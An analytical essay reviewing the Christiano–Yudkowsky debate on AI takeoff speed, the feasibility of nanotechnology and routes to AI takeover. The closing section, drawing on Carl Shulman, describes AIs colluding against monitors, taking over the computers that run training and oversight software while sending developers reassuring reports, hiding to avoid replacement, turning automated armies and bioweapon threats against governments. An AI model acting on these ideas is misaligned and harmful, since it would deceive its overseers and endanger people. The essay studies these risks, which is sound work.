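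Developers also learn much less from training about an AI's motives than about its abilities. Christiano himself says in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that, past some level of ability, AIs with very different motives would all perform well in training, because doing so would preserve their influence. An AI that wanted power would therefore have a reason to do excellent research. Its developers would know how capable it was without knowing what it would do once they could no longer stop it.

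Developers might also hide their AI's abilities. Yudkowsky imagined a company whose AI can design simple nanofactories that are not yet good enough to be decisive. A public demonstration would attract unwelcome attention and gain the company little, so its managers keep quiet and wait for a better version. Training the AI would not prevent this. Christiano's argument shows at most that somebody inside the company will see the intermediate systems. He needs much more than that to show that the rest of the world will change before nanotechnology arrives.

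### Would anyone use the weaker systems?

Weaker AIs can make humans obsolete only if people use them, and Yudkowsky doubted that people would be allowed to do so on a large scale. He told Christiano that the economy rejects small amounts of cleverness and rewards only amounts large enough to get around the rules. His example was e-gold, an early digital currency. A slightly better version would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal, so somebody had to invent Bitcoin. He also considered a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations almost worthless, since no existing city would rebuild its roads to suit it. He thought there might be a strange period of three months or two years with "half-genius" systems around, but that nobody would let them build houses.

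In Christiano and colleagues, Cotra and Christiano replied that AI could first transform work that regulators and consumers hardly see, such as chip design, software, manufacturing and shipping logistics, rather than house building. They said construction and healthcare would change late in any scenario and had little effect on the rest. Christiano thought some countries might refuse to build new factories and power lines, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He expected computing hardware, software and the research behind them to make up 10 to 20% of world output by the time AI took over its own improvement.

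Yudkowsky partly conceded this point, saying that AI speeding up the whole chip-making cycle would be a much bigger part of a foom than he usually imagined, even if world output rose by only about 10%. In his example, an industry that makes up 2.5% of world output quadruples. This adds only 7.5% to world output, which could be mistaken for a few years of good economic growth, although the world would be making four times as many chips.

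This example weakens the output-doubling test more than it weakens Christiano's claim about order. That claim requires AI to transform research, chip production and defence before anyone can develop nanotechnology. It could still be true if housebuilding and most of the economy adopted AI slowly, but not if laboratories and factories did.

Christiano himself said a hard takeoff is "very likely" if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, or can't, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day become willing. Unused ability would build up in the meantime, and the world would get several years of progress at once. His forecast of a soft takeoff therefore depends on companies using each new system promptly.

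Christiano expected this for a commercial reason, which he gave in the earlier essay that Yudkowsky was answering. If someone can raise a given sum to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier someone could have profited by raising half as much to train an AI that could merely transform it. Yudkowsky answered that this might be true and still make no difference, because a company could make a lot of money selling a superhuman translation system for six months and "everyone still dies". Christiano would then be right that a valuable weaker system came first, but six months would be too short for AI to take over the world's research.

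Byrnes objects in *Foom & Doom 1* that, with or without regulation, he expects nobody to deploy the next kind of AI before it reaches superintelligence, perhaps not even inside the company that makes it. It would need so few chips that its developers would not have to earn money quickly to pay for more. An engineer could spend a month making a much better version instead of preparing the current one for customers. Some developers might delay for safety reasons or because they thought a brain-like system might be conscious, and others would still be studying it. He allows that an early version might be earning money in something like robotics, without anyone treating it as a sign of what was coming.

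These reasons are convincing if the new design goes from unimpressive to superhuman in a few months, but much less so if that takes five years. A company that could automate a tenth of the world's office work would give up a fortune every month it kept tinkering instead of selling, and it would risk a rival selling the same thing. Byrnes's prediction about deployment therefore adds little to his prediction about speed. If he is right that very little research separates the first impressive system from superintelligence, Christiano's intermediate world never exists. If the gap is large, somebody will almost certainly sell the intermediate systems.

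### Would nanotechnology come late?

Christiano expects early AIs to manage big technical projects much as companies do. Developers would train them on small tasks with quick feedback, then combine their skills in large collaborations that include many people at first and fewer over time. A project to develop nanotechnology would probably need years of advances in chemistry, materials and automated laboratories, many of them valuable in themselves. An organisation able to complete it could already automate most ordinary research.

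He also thinks AI can transform the world before it understands more than people do. AI systems are fast and cheap to run, so a company could put a million copies of a merely competent researcher to work. That level of ability might be enough to replace most human researchers. Designing a class of machines that no human team has managed to build probably requires either much greater ability or an enormous amount of competent work, and that much work would transform other fields first.

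Yudkowsky's answer returns to the argument from human evolution. If AI develops a skill as general as ours, it might master hard fields soon after easy ones. An AI that can replace a chemist in March might be able to develop nanotechnology in April. Christiano would still be right that AI could replace chemists first, but the order would hardly matter.

Even if nanotechnology is harder than some other route to power, an AI might wait for it. A system with a 60% chance of defeating humanity by ordinary means would have good reason to keep behaving well if it expected to have a nearly certain method in two years. But while it waited, its developers might retrain or replace it, or another AI might act first. The more AI systems there are with conflicting goals, the more likely one of them is to try the ordinary method. Christiano's prediction that people would die in "more boring ways" is therefore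 most plausible in a world with many competing AIs, which is the world the rest of his argument describes.

### Using up the free energy

Even if weaker systems come first and people use them widely, a much stronger AI could still appear later and overpower all of them. Christiano answers that aligned AIs can reduce this danger by consuming the "free energy" that an unaligned one would need for explosive growth.

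Byrnes's examples of free energy include profitable businesses that nobody has started and computer chips that nobody has hacked, secured or made expensive by renting them for something else. They also include people whom an AI could manipulate, if no other AI has got to them first and nobody has taught them to resist. As weaker AIs start the businesses, fix the security holes and bid up the price of chips, a later AI has fewer easy gains available and has to outcompete systems that are already at work.

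Byrnes thinks this will fail because free energy depends on an agent's abilities and motives. A superintelligence can find a great deal of it in a world where a person or a mediocre AI would find none. An AI with no concern for people might see an opportunity in extortion that a well-behaved AI would leave alone. Well-behaved systems could remove that opportunity only by building defences, and Byrnes leaves aside whether defence can keep up with attack.

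He also expects that, in any plausible series of steps, at least one would release enough free energy to crush everything before it. A simple model gives some idea of how large a step would have to be. Suppose the whole transition makes AI a thousand times as productive per chip, in equal steps. At each step, one developer gets the improvement first and has 1% of the world's chips, while everyone else uses the previous version. If the new system is $k$ times as productive and runs on a share $s$ of the chips, its share of all AI work is

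$$\frac{ks}{ks + (1-s)}.$$

| Number of steps | Gain at each step | Leader's share of all AI work, with 1% of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 91% |
| 2 | 32-fold | 24% |
| 3 | 10-fold | 9% |
| 5 | 4-fold | 4% |

The leader overwhelms everyone if there is a single step, but is one competitor among many if there are five. Christiano looks right on these numbers, but Byrnes has two good replies. First, the model assumes that enough weak AIs can do anything a strong one can, which is often false. A thousand average chess players voting on each move would lose to a grandmaster. Second, an early lead can grow, because an AI that steals some chips can use them to steal more. A leader with 9% of all AI work might soon have half, unless the others notice and stop it.

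Weaker AIs could probably use up most of the opportunities they can recognise. This would be a real obstacle to a successor that was only somewhat better, but a poor defence against one that was hundreds of times better. The free-energy dispute therefore depends on how much capability increases from one system to the next, and it gives neither side much independent support.

One powerful AI could try to use up the free energy all at once, by securing or destroying every vulnerable data centre and then deleting itself. Byrnes points out that an AI able to do this would already have a decisive strategic advantage, so humanity would have avoided a takeover only because that AI chose not to keep its power.

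### Would society have adapted?

A related argument is that people could have better defences than Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario assumes. The scenario takes place in a world with roughly today's medicine, security and weapons, but if AI becomes able to develop nanotechnology only after it has transformed other research, people will have much better ones by then. They will also have watched nanotechnology develop. Early, clumsy versions would spread among many companies and governments, which could prepare for the obvious attacks before anyone could carry them out. In an extreme version of the argument, people may already have moved their minds into computers, where no disease could harm them.

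Mind uploading is a weak example, since it might easily prove harder than nanotechnology. The general argument is better, but it assumes that progress will be gradual, and nobody has a reliable theory of how much a given investment in AI will improve its abilities. Forecasts can also make progress look more gradual than it will be. Suppose a jump is certain to happen in one of the next ten years, and each year is equally likely. The average forecast will rise by a tenth of the jump each year, even though the actual jump will happen all at once.

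Humanity might also fail to use the defences it has. In 2019 Christiano thought it was 50–50 whether humanity would rise to a challenge of this size, and he wrote in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the Covid pandemic had made him less confident. Yudkowsky drew the same lesson, complaining that rich countries had not hurried to build more vaccine factories once they had enough doses for themselves.

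Better defences might also need AI to run them. If AI systems monitor the laboratories, guard the networks and control the weapons, people are well protected against a lone rogue system but badly exposed if the defending systems turn against them. Adapting this way makes a surprise attack with nanotechnology less likely, but it could make a coup with ordinary weapons easier.

### A sudden coup after gradual progress

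Christiano thinks AI could go from doing a tiny minority of the world's intellectual work to doing a large majority in a few years, so his argument does not predict that people will have plenty of time. He does not expect a clear warning, and thinks there may be no strong consensus that AI is catastrophically dangerous until it already poses a meaningful risk of extinction every year. He sees very little chance that humanity would keep meaningful control of its future if very powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere.

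Gradual progress could still end in the abrupt coup that he considers possible. The coup might come sooner if people had put AI in charge of armed robots, but he doesn't think it would come much sooner. He thinks less than a year would separate a world in which AI does only research from one with "killer robots everywhere". Obsolescence could therefore precede a takeover by only a few months, too little time for most governments to pass a law.

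His gradualism matters more for researchers than for the public. If weaker systems resemble stronger ones, researchers can experiment on them and learn from their failures. He rejects the claim that nothing learned before the first critical test will be useful. But he thinks companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to learn those lessons in time.

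### The evidence in 2026

In 2021 Christiano expected that, well before any catastrophe, AI would make people and AI together twice as productive at improving AI. He meant the actual increase in output, after accounting for every delay and bottleneck. The next doubling in speed might take another six months, and the one after that three.

METR found that progress at Anthropic had nearly doubled, which suggests that one company is close to the milestone, though the estimate is uncertain and Christiano was talking about the whole field. The finding still favours his view that AI becomes very useful for research before it can overpower humanity. Yudkowsky had told him that AI doing all of the AI research sounded like something that happens after the end of the world. By August 2026, AI led about a quarter of the AI research at Anthropic. That doesn't refute Yudkowsky, who was talking about all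 of the research, but the intermediate stage Christiano described exists in at least one company.

Wide use of AI is still a long way from obsolescence, because work in an office where everyone uses AI may still stop when the staff leave. Counts of firms and users measure how many people have access to AI, but not whether it could replace them. Output per developer can mislead too, because a programmer who writes twice as much code may not have finished twice as many useful programs. OpenAI's survey of what its researchers would give up to keep their coding agents came closer to measuring dependence. A measure of obsolescence would instead have to estimate how much of the work would continue if the people left.

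Christiano also thought it very likely that world output would grow by 10% in a single year before any catastrophe. Yudkowsky agreed that such growth would look like the beginning of Christiano's scenario if AI had clearly caused it. Recent growth is far below 10%, which fits Yudkowsky's forecast and the early stages of Christiano's scenario equally well.

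## What nanotechnology adds to the story, and whether an AI could build it quickly

Christiano expects nanotechnology to arrive late because he thinks it is hard to invent. Yudkowsky's best-known takeover scenario, from his 2022 list, assumes that a superintelligence would find it easy. In it, an AI with internet access uses commercial laboratory services and an unwitting human helper to make a primitive molecular-scale factory. This factory builds tougher machines about the size of bacteria, which copy themselves using sunlight and common elements from the air. They spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

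Yudkowsky offers this scenario as a lower bound on what a superintelligence could do, not as a prediction. He argues that if he can think of a method this effective, something much smarter than he is will find one at least as good.

Yudkowsky's argument requires both that the machines are possible and that an AI could develop them before anyone stopped it. If the machines are physically impossible, the scenario sets no lower bound. If even a superintelligence would need 50 years to develop them, the scenario is little guide to what an AI could do next year. Most of the published research concerns whether the machines are possible.

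### Three jobs at once

Much of this story depends on nanotechnology, most obviously the AI's ability to defeat resistance. If the machines are already inside everyone when they strike, there is no war to fight, however many soldiers or loyal AI systems the other side has.

The machines also replace human workers. Yudkowsky has argued that a superintelligence would have no reason to kill the people who keep its computers running until it had its own manufacturing, so he doesn't accept an engineered disease as a substitute for the machines. A disease could kill the workers but couldn't run a power station or make chips, while molecular machines that can build almost anything could do all three.

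Nanotechnology's third role in the story is to let the AI prepare quickly and in secret. An AI that needed mines, factories and cargo ships would probably spend years building them, in view of satellites and neighbours. A molecular factory could start as a speck in one laboratory. Other technologies could fill each of the three roles separately, and robots are the obvious replacement for workers, but it is harder to find one technology that fills all three.

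The small starting size matters because the machines copy themselves. Suppose an AI controls robots that can build more robots, and their number doubles once a year. A thousandfold increase takes ten doublings, since $2^{10} \approx 1{,}000$, and therefore ten years. Now suppose the AI has a microgram of molecular replicators and wants a thousand tonnes. That is an increase of $10^{15}$, which takes

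$$\log_2 10^{15} \approx 50 \text{ doublings}.$$

At one doubling an hour, the AI has its thousand tonnes in about two days.

| Time per doubling | Thousandfold increase | A microgram to a thousand tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 10 hours | 2 days |
| One day | 10 days | 7 weeks |
| One week | 10 weeks | just under a year |
| One year | 10 years | 50 years |

The hourly rate is an assumption. Nobody has shown that such a machine could copy itself at all, let alone in an hour. Some bacteria double in about 20 minutes with plenty of food, so an hour isn't absurd for something of that size. But the machines in the scenario would have to live on sunlight and air, as algae do, and algae usually take several hours to a few days to double.

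The story would still hold if this number were far off. Even at one doubling a week, the replicators would far outgrow the robots within a year. Most of the growth would also come at the end. With hourly doubling, there would be only about a kilogram of machines 20 hours before there were a thousand tonnes, so people would have little chance to notice.

However, every row of the table starts with a working replicator. Fast copying does nothing to shorten the time it takes to invent one.

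### Drexler's proposal and his critics

The engineer K. Eric Drexler brought the idea to a wide audience in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, and worked out much of the physics in his 1991 doctoral thesis. He proposed factories with belts, gears and robotic arms at the scale of molecules. Chemists usually make a substance by mixing ingredients and letting the molecules collide at random. Drexler's machines would hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen point on the product, a process called *mechanosynthesis*. A factory that could put each piece where its program specified could make many different products, including another factory.

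Living cells show that something of this kind is possible. Every cell contains ribosomes, molecular machines that join amino acids into proteins in the order set by genetic instructions. Drexler's critics accept this but doubt that engineers could do the same with stiff, dry machinery and a much wider range of materials.

The most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize in chemistry for discovering buckyballs, which are hollow carbon molecules. According to the encyclopedia article *K. Eric Drexler*, Smalley first objected that "fat fingers" made molecular manufacturing impossible, because an assembler would have to control many atoms at once and its manipulators, themselves made of atoms, would be too bulky to fit around them. He also thought that atoms would stick to the manipulators. Drexler answered that he had never proposed a finger for every atom, and that enzymes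 and ribosomes work without fingers. They argued in *Chemical and Engineering News* in December 2003 without reaching agreement. By then Smalley was saying that workable nanomachines would have to resemble enzymes.

The physicist Richard Jones developed a related objection in his book *Soft Machines*. At this scale, heat shakes everything and surfaces cling together. Both effects hinder a stiff machine, but a cell uses them, letting molecules drift until they meet the right partner and bind. Jones's argument counts against miniature gears and conveyor belts, but it leaves open how powerful a more cell-like machine could be.

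Most work now called nanotechnology does not aim to build assemblers. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) describes a conference of Drexler's Foresight Institute that had finally attracted leading chemists and physicists, with a Nobel laureate as keynote speaker. It also raises the possibility that nanoscience would leave Drexler behind. In 1993 he predicted that electronic devices would shrink to molecular dimensions around 2015, putting a million of the day's supercomputers in a pocket, according to an Elon University archive. *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, a June 2015 review of his larger idea by the charity evaluator GiveWell, reports no consensus on whether the technology was feasible and little explicit academic work on it, although related subjects such as DNA nanotechnology were active.

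### An attempt to build with diamond

A few researchers did try to take the first step. In the early 2000s Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, both theorists, started the Nanofactory Collaboration. They planned to demonstrate mechanosynthesis on diamond, use it to assemble complex structures, run many tools in parallel and finally build a nanofactory. They expected to finish everything except the nanofactory by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

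They chose diamond because it is extremely strong and stiff. The related word "diamondoid" has caused some confusion because most chemists use it for a family of small, cage-shaped molecules of carbon and hydrogen, while advocates of molecular manufacturing use it for almost any strong, stiff solid, including sapphire. Yudkowsky seems to have coined the phrase "diamondoid bacteria" for the machines in his scenario.

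The best account of what became of the project is *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023), by a pseudonymous computational physicist who simulates nanoscale materials. After reading the collaboration's papers, titotal found that all of them were theoretical. One, which titotal treats as typical, simulated a tool for placing a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. A tool can't simply grip atoms at this scale, so it has to form a chemical bond with the pair to carry it and break that bond to let go. In the simulation, the pair bonded readily with the surface, but when the tool pulled away, the pair could reach a lower energy by leaving with it than by staying. The better of two versions failed to deposit its atoms in four of five runs, and the other failed every time.

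This is a specific case of Smalley's sticking problem, though it may be solvable. A later paper claimed that the better tool succeeded every time in a more advanced simulation. That seemed unlikely to titotal, who did not feel able to assess the claim properly.

Even a tool that usually works may be far too unreliable for manufacturing. If each placement succeeds with probability $p$, and the factory can't correct mistakes, the chance of placing $n$ pieces without an error is $p^n$. At 99.9% reliability, a structure of a thousand pieces comes out right only 37% of the time. To match that 37% with a million pieces, the tool could fail only once per million placements on average. The simulated tools also interfered with each other, which is a problem for a plan that needs vast numbers of them working side by side. Two could fuse when they met, and one could become useless by pulling hydrogen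 off its neighbour.

The collaboration had one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham. Moriarty had earlier written a detailed critique of the proposals, but thought the research worth doing. In emails to titotal, he explained that his group spent ten months on diamond and got only a few poor images of its surface. Their instrument scanned the surface with a very fine tip. On silicon, researchers can repair a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the sample. Diamond is too hard for that, so the team had to move the tip to a piece of metal, restore it there, and bring it back. Without good images, they couldn't have known whether they had placed an atom. The team moved to silicon and had more success, using a tip to operate a mechanical switch on the surface.

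The project seems to have ended in the early 2010s without depositing any carbon on diamond. Moriarty said of Yudkowsky's scenario that "marauding swarms of nanobots won't be with us anytime soon." Researchers at IBM had used a probe to spell the company's name in xenon atoms in 1990, but 33 years later, he said, nobody had used one to assemble even a rudimentary three-dimensional structure. The review's estimate is that nanofactories are at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they ever work.

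This record is good evidence that the problem is difficult, and it shows that a practical nuisance such as mending a tip can make years of calculation useless. But one small team's ten months of work on one material tells us little about what is physically possible. The 60-year guess also assumes that research would continue at the same rate, when hardly anyone was doing any. Part of the delay is due to neglect, which a large workforce of AI researchers could end immediately.

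### What Yudkowsky forecast in 1999

People who expected nanotechnology soon, including Yudkowsky, have a poor forecasting record. Critics quote one of his forecasts in two different ways. In a 1999 passage quoted by titotal, Yudkowsky reports that Drexler was giving a rough date of 2015 for the technology's arrival and adds that his own guess is "no later than 2010". Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, a Guardian review of Yudkowsky's recent book, says Yudkowsky claimed that nanotechnology would *destroy humanity* by 2010.

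*The Plan to Singularity* (Yudkowsky, 1999) supports the first reading. Yudkowsky initially gave even odds that nanotechnology would exist by 2012 and a 95% chance that it would arrive between 2002 and 2020. After news of technical breakthroughs and large investments, he moved the even-odds date to 2010 or earlier. These estimates were for when nanotechnology would be invented, assuming that research continued at its then-current pace and that advanced AI did not arrive first.

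He also forecast destruction as a consequence, writing in the same document that, without intervention, his projection of the future ended with nanotechnological weapons destroying the world. He expected events to move quickly. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) answered a correspondent who had quoted his view that virtually everything Drexler described would follow within a year of the first assembler. According to *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo*, a later post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he forecast in 1999 that a nanotechnology catastrophe would happen between 2003 and 2015, with a chance of human extinction above 70%. The Guardian's version therefore attaches the date of one prediction to the content of another, but it doesn't greatly exaggerate how worried he was.

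In 1999 Yudkowsky also saw AI as the remedy. He planned to build a self-improving AI by 2010, preferably by 2005, so that it would arrive before nanotechnology did. He has since told readers to treat anything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person. His failed nanotechnology forecast still shows how easily someone who knew Drexler's designs well could underestimate the engineering. But that forecast was about human research, and his present argument is about a superintelligence.

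### Proteins and DNA

Advances in protein research have made the early part of the 2022 scenario look more plausible. Critics used to ask Yudkowsky how even a superintelligence could predict the way a protein folds, since the calculation would take far too long in the worst case. They ask less often now that AlphaFold 2, an AI system from DeepMind, can predict the shapes of most proteins well. Researchers also use AI to design proteins that don't exist in nature. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry was awarded for work on both protein structure prediction and protein design.

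AlphaFold shows that an AI can find a good shortcut where a worst-case analysis suggests there is none. But it learned from a public archive of protein structures that laboratories had been adding to since the 1970s. No comparable archive exists for placing atoms on diamond, so an AI might have to run the experiments first to find a similar shortcut there.

Researchers have also made progress with DNA machines. They can fold DNA into boxes, spheres and flasks, and one team used a DNA device to attack tumours in mice. A British group built a molecular arm that picks up a cargo molecule, moves it and puts it down, driven by changes in the surrounding chemicals. These devices do some of what Drexler wanted, but they are soft, slow and specialised, and they do not build copies of themselves.

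In Yudkowsky's scenario, soft biological machines build the first hard ones. Drexler also proposed starting with biology. In a review, titotal objects that this doesn't solve the chemistry at the next stage, because two reactive tools will still stick together if a protein is holding them. A precisely controlled laboratory instrument might well hold them better than a protein would.

Yudkowsky has also suggested that a superintelligence might modify algae until they could build what it needed. Algae are already tiny, solar-powered factories that copy themselves, so the AI would not have to invent self-replication. But to do without people, it would need the algae to produce computing hardware, and nobody knows whether anything descended from a living cell could do that well enough.

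### What a superintelligence would change

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, raised a different objection in the discussion under titotal's review. He agreed that ordinary human science probably wouldn't produce nanofactories in our lifetimes, but asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years or less. If they needed ten years or more, he thought they would probably have better ways of taking over by then, which is close to Christiano's view.

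The two gave rough odds:

| Claim | Kokotajlo | titotal |
|---|---|---|
| A self-copying nanofactory made of diamond-like material is possible | about 80% | 0 to 10% |
| Some self-copying technology well beyond ordinary life is possible, in any material | 95% | above 95% for something better than bacteria, with no idea how much better |
| A million superintelligences would build something like a nanofactory in a few years | about 50% | probably not |

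Their large disagreement about diamond matters less than it seems, because Kokotajlo gave only about a 5% chance that a future nanofactory would use it. He expected superintelligences to settle for a material that was good enough and easier to make. He also admitted that he had more or less made up his 50% figure, and suspected that his opponent had done the same.

They disagreed more usefully about what would delay the project. Kokotajlo thought a million superintelligences would have plenty of clever ideas, so the limit would be either computing power for simulations or data from experiments, though he couldn't decide which.

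Simulation is a serious limit because accurate quantum chemistry needs much more computation as the system gets larger. For one standard high-accuracy method, the computation grows as the seventh power of the system's size. Doubling the number of atoms therefore takes $2^7 = 128$ times as much computation, and a million times as much computing power only lets a chemist simulate something about seven times as large. Faster methods scale much better, but their errors can matter when predicting whether an atom sticks to the tool or the surface. Machine learning can sometimes reproduce the high-accuracy results with little computation, but researchers would still need experiments to find out where those predictions fail.

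The reviewer thought laboratory work would be the main obstacle for an AI working in secret. The AI would have to either work at the pace of human technicians or wait for people to build an automated laboratory, which would probably take more than a few years. Kokotajlo replied that the work need not go at a human pace, because superintelligences could direct people's every movement. He added that with an obedient nation's help, they might have a specialised automated laboratory in less than a year.

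The length of each experiment could determine whether an AI can build nanotechnology quickly. If the first replicator requires a thousand rounds of testing, each dependent on the result of the last, the project takes 19 years at a week per round, under three years at a day per round, and six weeks at an hour per round. A million brilliant researchers can reduce the number of rounds by guessing better or testing many designs at once, but they can't start a round before they have the result it depends on. Nobody knows whether the number of rounds needed is closer to ten or to a million.

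Kokotajlo had a way of handling that ignorance. He suggested spreading one's uncertainty over many *orders of magnitude*, or tenfold increases, in the amount of research required. As an illustration, he gave the first tenfold increase beyond all human effort so far a 5% chance of being enough, the next one 5% of the remaining probability, and so on. If each increase gets a share $q$ of what remains, the chance of success after $n$ of them is

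$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

| Share for each tenfold increase | 3 increases (a thousandfold) | 6 increases (a millionfold) | 12 increases (a trillionfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 26% | 46% |
| 10% | 27% | 47% | 72% |
| 20% | 49% | 74% | 93% |

With the illustrative 5%, Kokotajlo's even odds would require more than a trillion times as much research as humans have done. Because so few people have worked on the problem, a million fast AIs might do a million times as much thinking about it, but it is hard to see how they could run a million times as many experiments in a few years. To defend 50%, he would have to argue for a larger share than 5%, or show that thought and simulation can replace most of the laboratory work. He may well be able to, since 5% was only an example and a problem that hardly anyone has studied may need only a modest amount of further work.

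He also argued that someone in 1600 who judged future inventions by the research methods of the day might have put flying machines 5,000 years away, because nobody could have foreseen how much research would speed up. The reply was that "at least 100 years" would have been correct, and that for every idea that changed the world, a hundred others proved impractical or too expensive. This is a fair answer to the claim that nanotechnology is inevitable, but it leaves open how long the successful ideas would take with a million superintelligences working on them.

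Kokotajlo's most favourable assumptions also weaken the takeover story. He said he wasn't assuming secrecy, which he thought would slow the project considerably. But the nanotechnology in Yudkowsky's scenario is supposed to keep the preparations hidden. An AI that openly commands a country and its laboratories has given up that secrecy, and somebody in the country might warn the rest of the world. The reviewer asked why an AI that could prevent this by controlling people's minds would need nanotechnology.

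### From "diamondoid" to "covalently bonded"

Yudkowsky joined the discussion on 8 November 2023, writing that he had mostly stopped saying "diamondoid" and now tried to say "covalently bonded", because the older word made people worry about the lack of a known way to build diamond by mechanosynthesis. Covalent bonds, in which atoms share electrons, are strong. They run along the chain of a protein, but the folded chain keeps its shape mostly through much weaker forces. Yudkowsky's idea is that a designer could make something as small as a bacterium but much tougher by using strong bonds where evolution used weak ones.

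In reply, titotal pointed out that existing bacteria are full of covalent bonds, so the new term doesn't distinguish the imagined machines from bacteria. Stronger bonds are also not always better, because a machine has to release what it is assembling. The simulated diamond tool failed because it held on too tightly.

Another commenter, Muireall, pointed out a larger problem with giving up diamond. Stiffness was supposed to let Drexler's machines put every atom in the right place every time. In a softer material, parts drift, each step succeeds only with some probability, and the system needs more machinery to repair and recycle its mistakes. The system starts to look like a cell and may be no easier to design than one. Yudkowsky's change of wording avoids the disappointing experiments on diamond but loses much of the support of Drexler's calculations, which were about stiff machines. He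 has long cited that detailed analysis as his reason for treating nanotechnology as a lower bound.

### Estimating one technology at a time

The disagreement has lasted partly because few people have tried to estimate how much work the technology would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (July 2026) makes this criticism of forecasts of life after superintelligence in general. Its main example is Ajeya Cotra's prediction that a civilisation of superhuman AIs would probably develop molecular nanotechnology, or something equally startling, within a year or two. Epoch finds it quite plausible that AI could improve very quickly once it automates AI research, but is less sure that a shortage of capable workers is the main constraint on every other technology.

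Epoch proposes that researchers precisely define one technology and state their assumptions about the AI: how many workers there are, how fast they think, and what equipment they control. They would then estimate how long the AI would need, and vary the assumptions to see which ones matter. Epoch could think of only one public example, Damon Binder's design for a minimal solar power system in an economy with abundant robot labour. Binder calculated that the system could double in size within weeks. If he is right, ordinary machinery might close much of the gap between the yearly and hourly doublings in the comparison above.

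Some inventions were worked out long before anyone could build them. Epoch AI cites Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed in 1903 that liquid-fuelled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space, and Arthur C. Clarke, who described communications satellites about 19 years early. Epoch admits that it picked successes. Rockets were also easier to analyse than nanotechnology, because Tsiolkovsky could calculate his answer from the exhaust speed and the proportion of fuel. A nanofactory depends on thousands of chemical details, any one of which might fail as the carbon tool did. Drexler's thesis, like Tsiolkovsky's calculation, argues that a machine is possible, and even a sound proof of that can leave decades of development.

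Epoch answers the objection that nobody can model a superintelligence by proposing to model something weaker, such as a billion AIs that are each as good as the best human experts. If they could build nanotechnology within a few years, smarter AIs could too. This would give Yudkowsky the lower bound he wants, with an argument that nanotechnology could be built quickly as well as that it is physically possible.

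A negative result would be less conclusive, because a superintelligence might succeed where a billion expert-level AIs couldn't. Anyone who argues this would still have to explain which obstacle the extra intelligence removes. Better ideas could reduce the number of experiments, but they would do much less to shorten the time it takes to prepare a surface, repair a tip or build the first automated laboratory. For a takeover, the estimate would also have to account for the difficulty of hiding the work, since an AI working in secret could use only as much equipment as it could take without anyone noticing.

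## Seizing power with existing or foreseeable technology

In Yudkowsky's scenario, molecular machines overcome resistance, replace human workers and let the AI prepare quickly in secret. Without them, an AI could use a different technology for each job and do the jobs at different times. Carl Shulman, a researcher who studies the long-run effects of advanced AI, explained how this might work in a 2023 podcast interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*. Shulman thought that nanotechnology, or a biological equivalent, would make a takeover much easier if feasible. He concentrated on methods that need less invention, because many people doubt nanotechnology and few had described the alternatives concretely.

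### Losing control of the computers

Shulman's scenario begins with many AI systems, all of which would take over if they saw a good opportunity. Safety plans that use one AI to watch another would then fail, because the watcher would join in.

He expects the decisive failure to be in computer security. Long before an AI can openly command weapons, its developers will be testing it and training it not to do so. They will rely on software to adjust the AI in response to human ratings, inspect its internal workings, and limit what it can do on the internet. An AI that gains control of the computers running this software can change it and then send its developers reassuring reports. Developers might make this easier by having AI write the software.

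The AI doesn't have to escape to do any of this, and Shulman thinks it might do better to stay. The few giant data centres are easy to find, but their owners will keep supplying chips, electricity and new projects as long as they are happy. People could lose control at this stage and not find out for years.

Ordinary deception would thus give the AI the secrecy that nanotechnology provides in Yudkowsky's story. Shulman also stresses that this deception would be hard. Training rewards an AI for the answers that people rate most highly, including when they ask it how to put down a robot rebellion or when it would lie to them. Human plotters have never had to organise a coup while their superiors rewarded them for revealing it. This is one reason he put the chance of a forcible takeover at only one in four or one in five, depending on the day, though he had described several ways it could happen.

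### Waiting for people to build the robots

Patient AIs could avoid hostile acts for some time while people, with the AIs' help, build chip factories, robots and automated weapons. Eventually a government would give its largely automated army an order, and the army would not obey. The AIs would not have had to invent a weapon or fight a war. They may not even need an existing army, since they would also be operating the factories and could use them to build one.

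Patel asked why anybody would allow this, and Shulman cited international rivalry. A country that is a year or two ahead in AI can safely put off building robot armies that might one day overthrow it. As its rivals catch up, it may decide that waiting is more dangerous than building them. Binder (2026) illustrates the pressure in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* by noting that if an automated economy doubles every year, a country with a two-year head start has four times its rival's production.

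Patel also hoped that people would not let a single AI control every robot. Shulman replied that dividing control would not help if compromised AIs had designed all the systems and given them hidden weaknesses.

This version requires little new science beyond the AI itself, and companies are already trying to build most of the machines. However, the AIs have to keep their secret until the machines are built, while developers continue replacing old models with new ones. As with waiting for nanotechnology, the risk of being replaced or discovered gives them a reason to act sooner.

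### Acting before the robots exist

An AI that acts early has great intellectual ability but very little hardware, so Shulman expects it to favour methods that depend on knowledge. For example, it could steal money by hacking, as the North Korean government does. Tens of billions of dollars would not buy an army to match a major country's, but would pay for people to do physical work, perhaps without knowing who employed them.

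The AI's most important early asset might be the threat of biological weapons, which require less heavy equipment than nuclear weapons. Shulman thinks an AI able to kill most of humanity with them could negotiate like a nuclear superpower. A government that discovered the AI's plot would want to destroy the data centres, but might not dare. At first the AI could ask only to be left alone while it built robots.

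Patel objected that a government should accept the death of most of its population rather than hand the future to a machine. Shulman thought the people deciding would see it differently, because they could either die immediately or accept a promise of good treatment that might be true and hope to catch up later.

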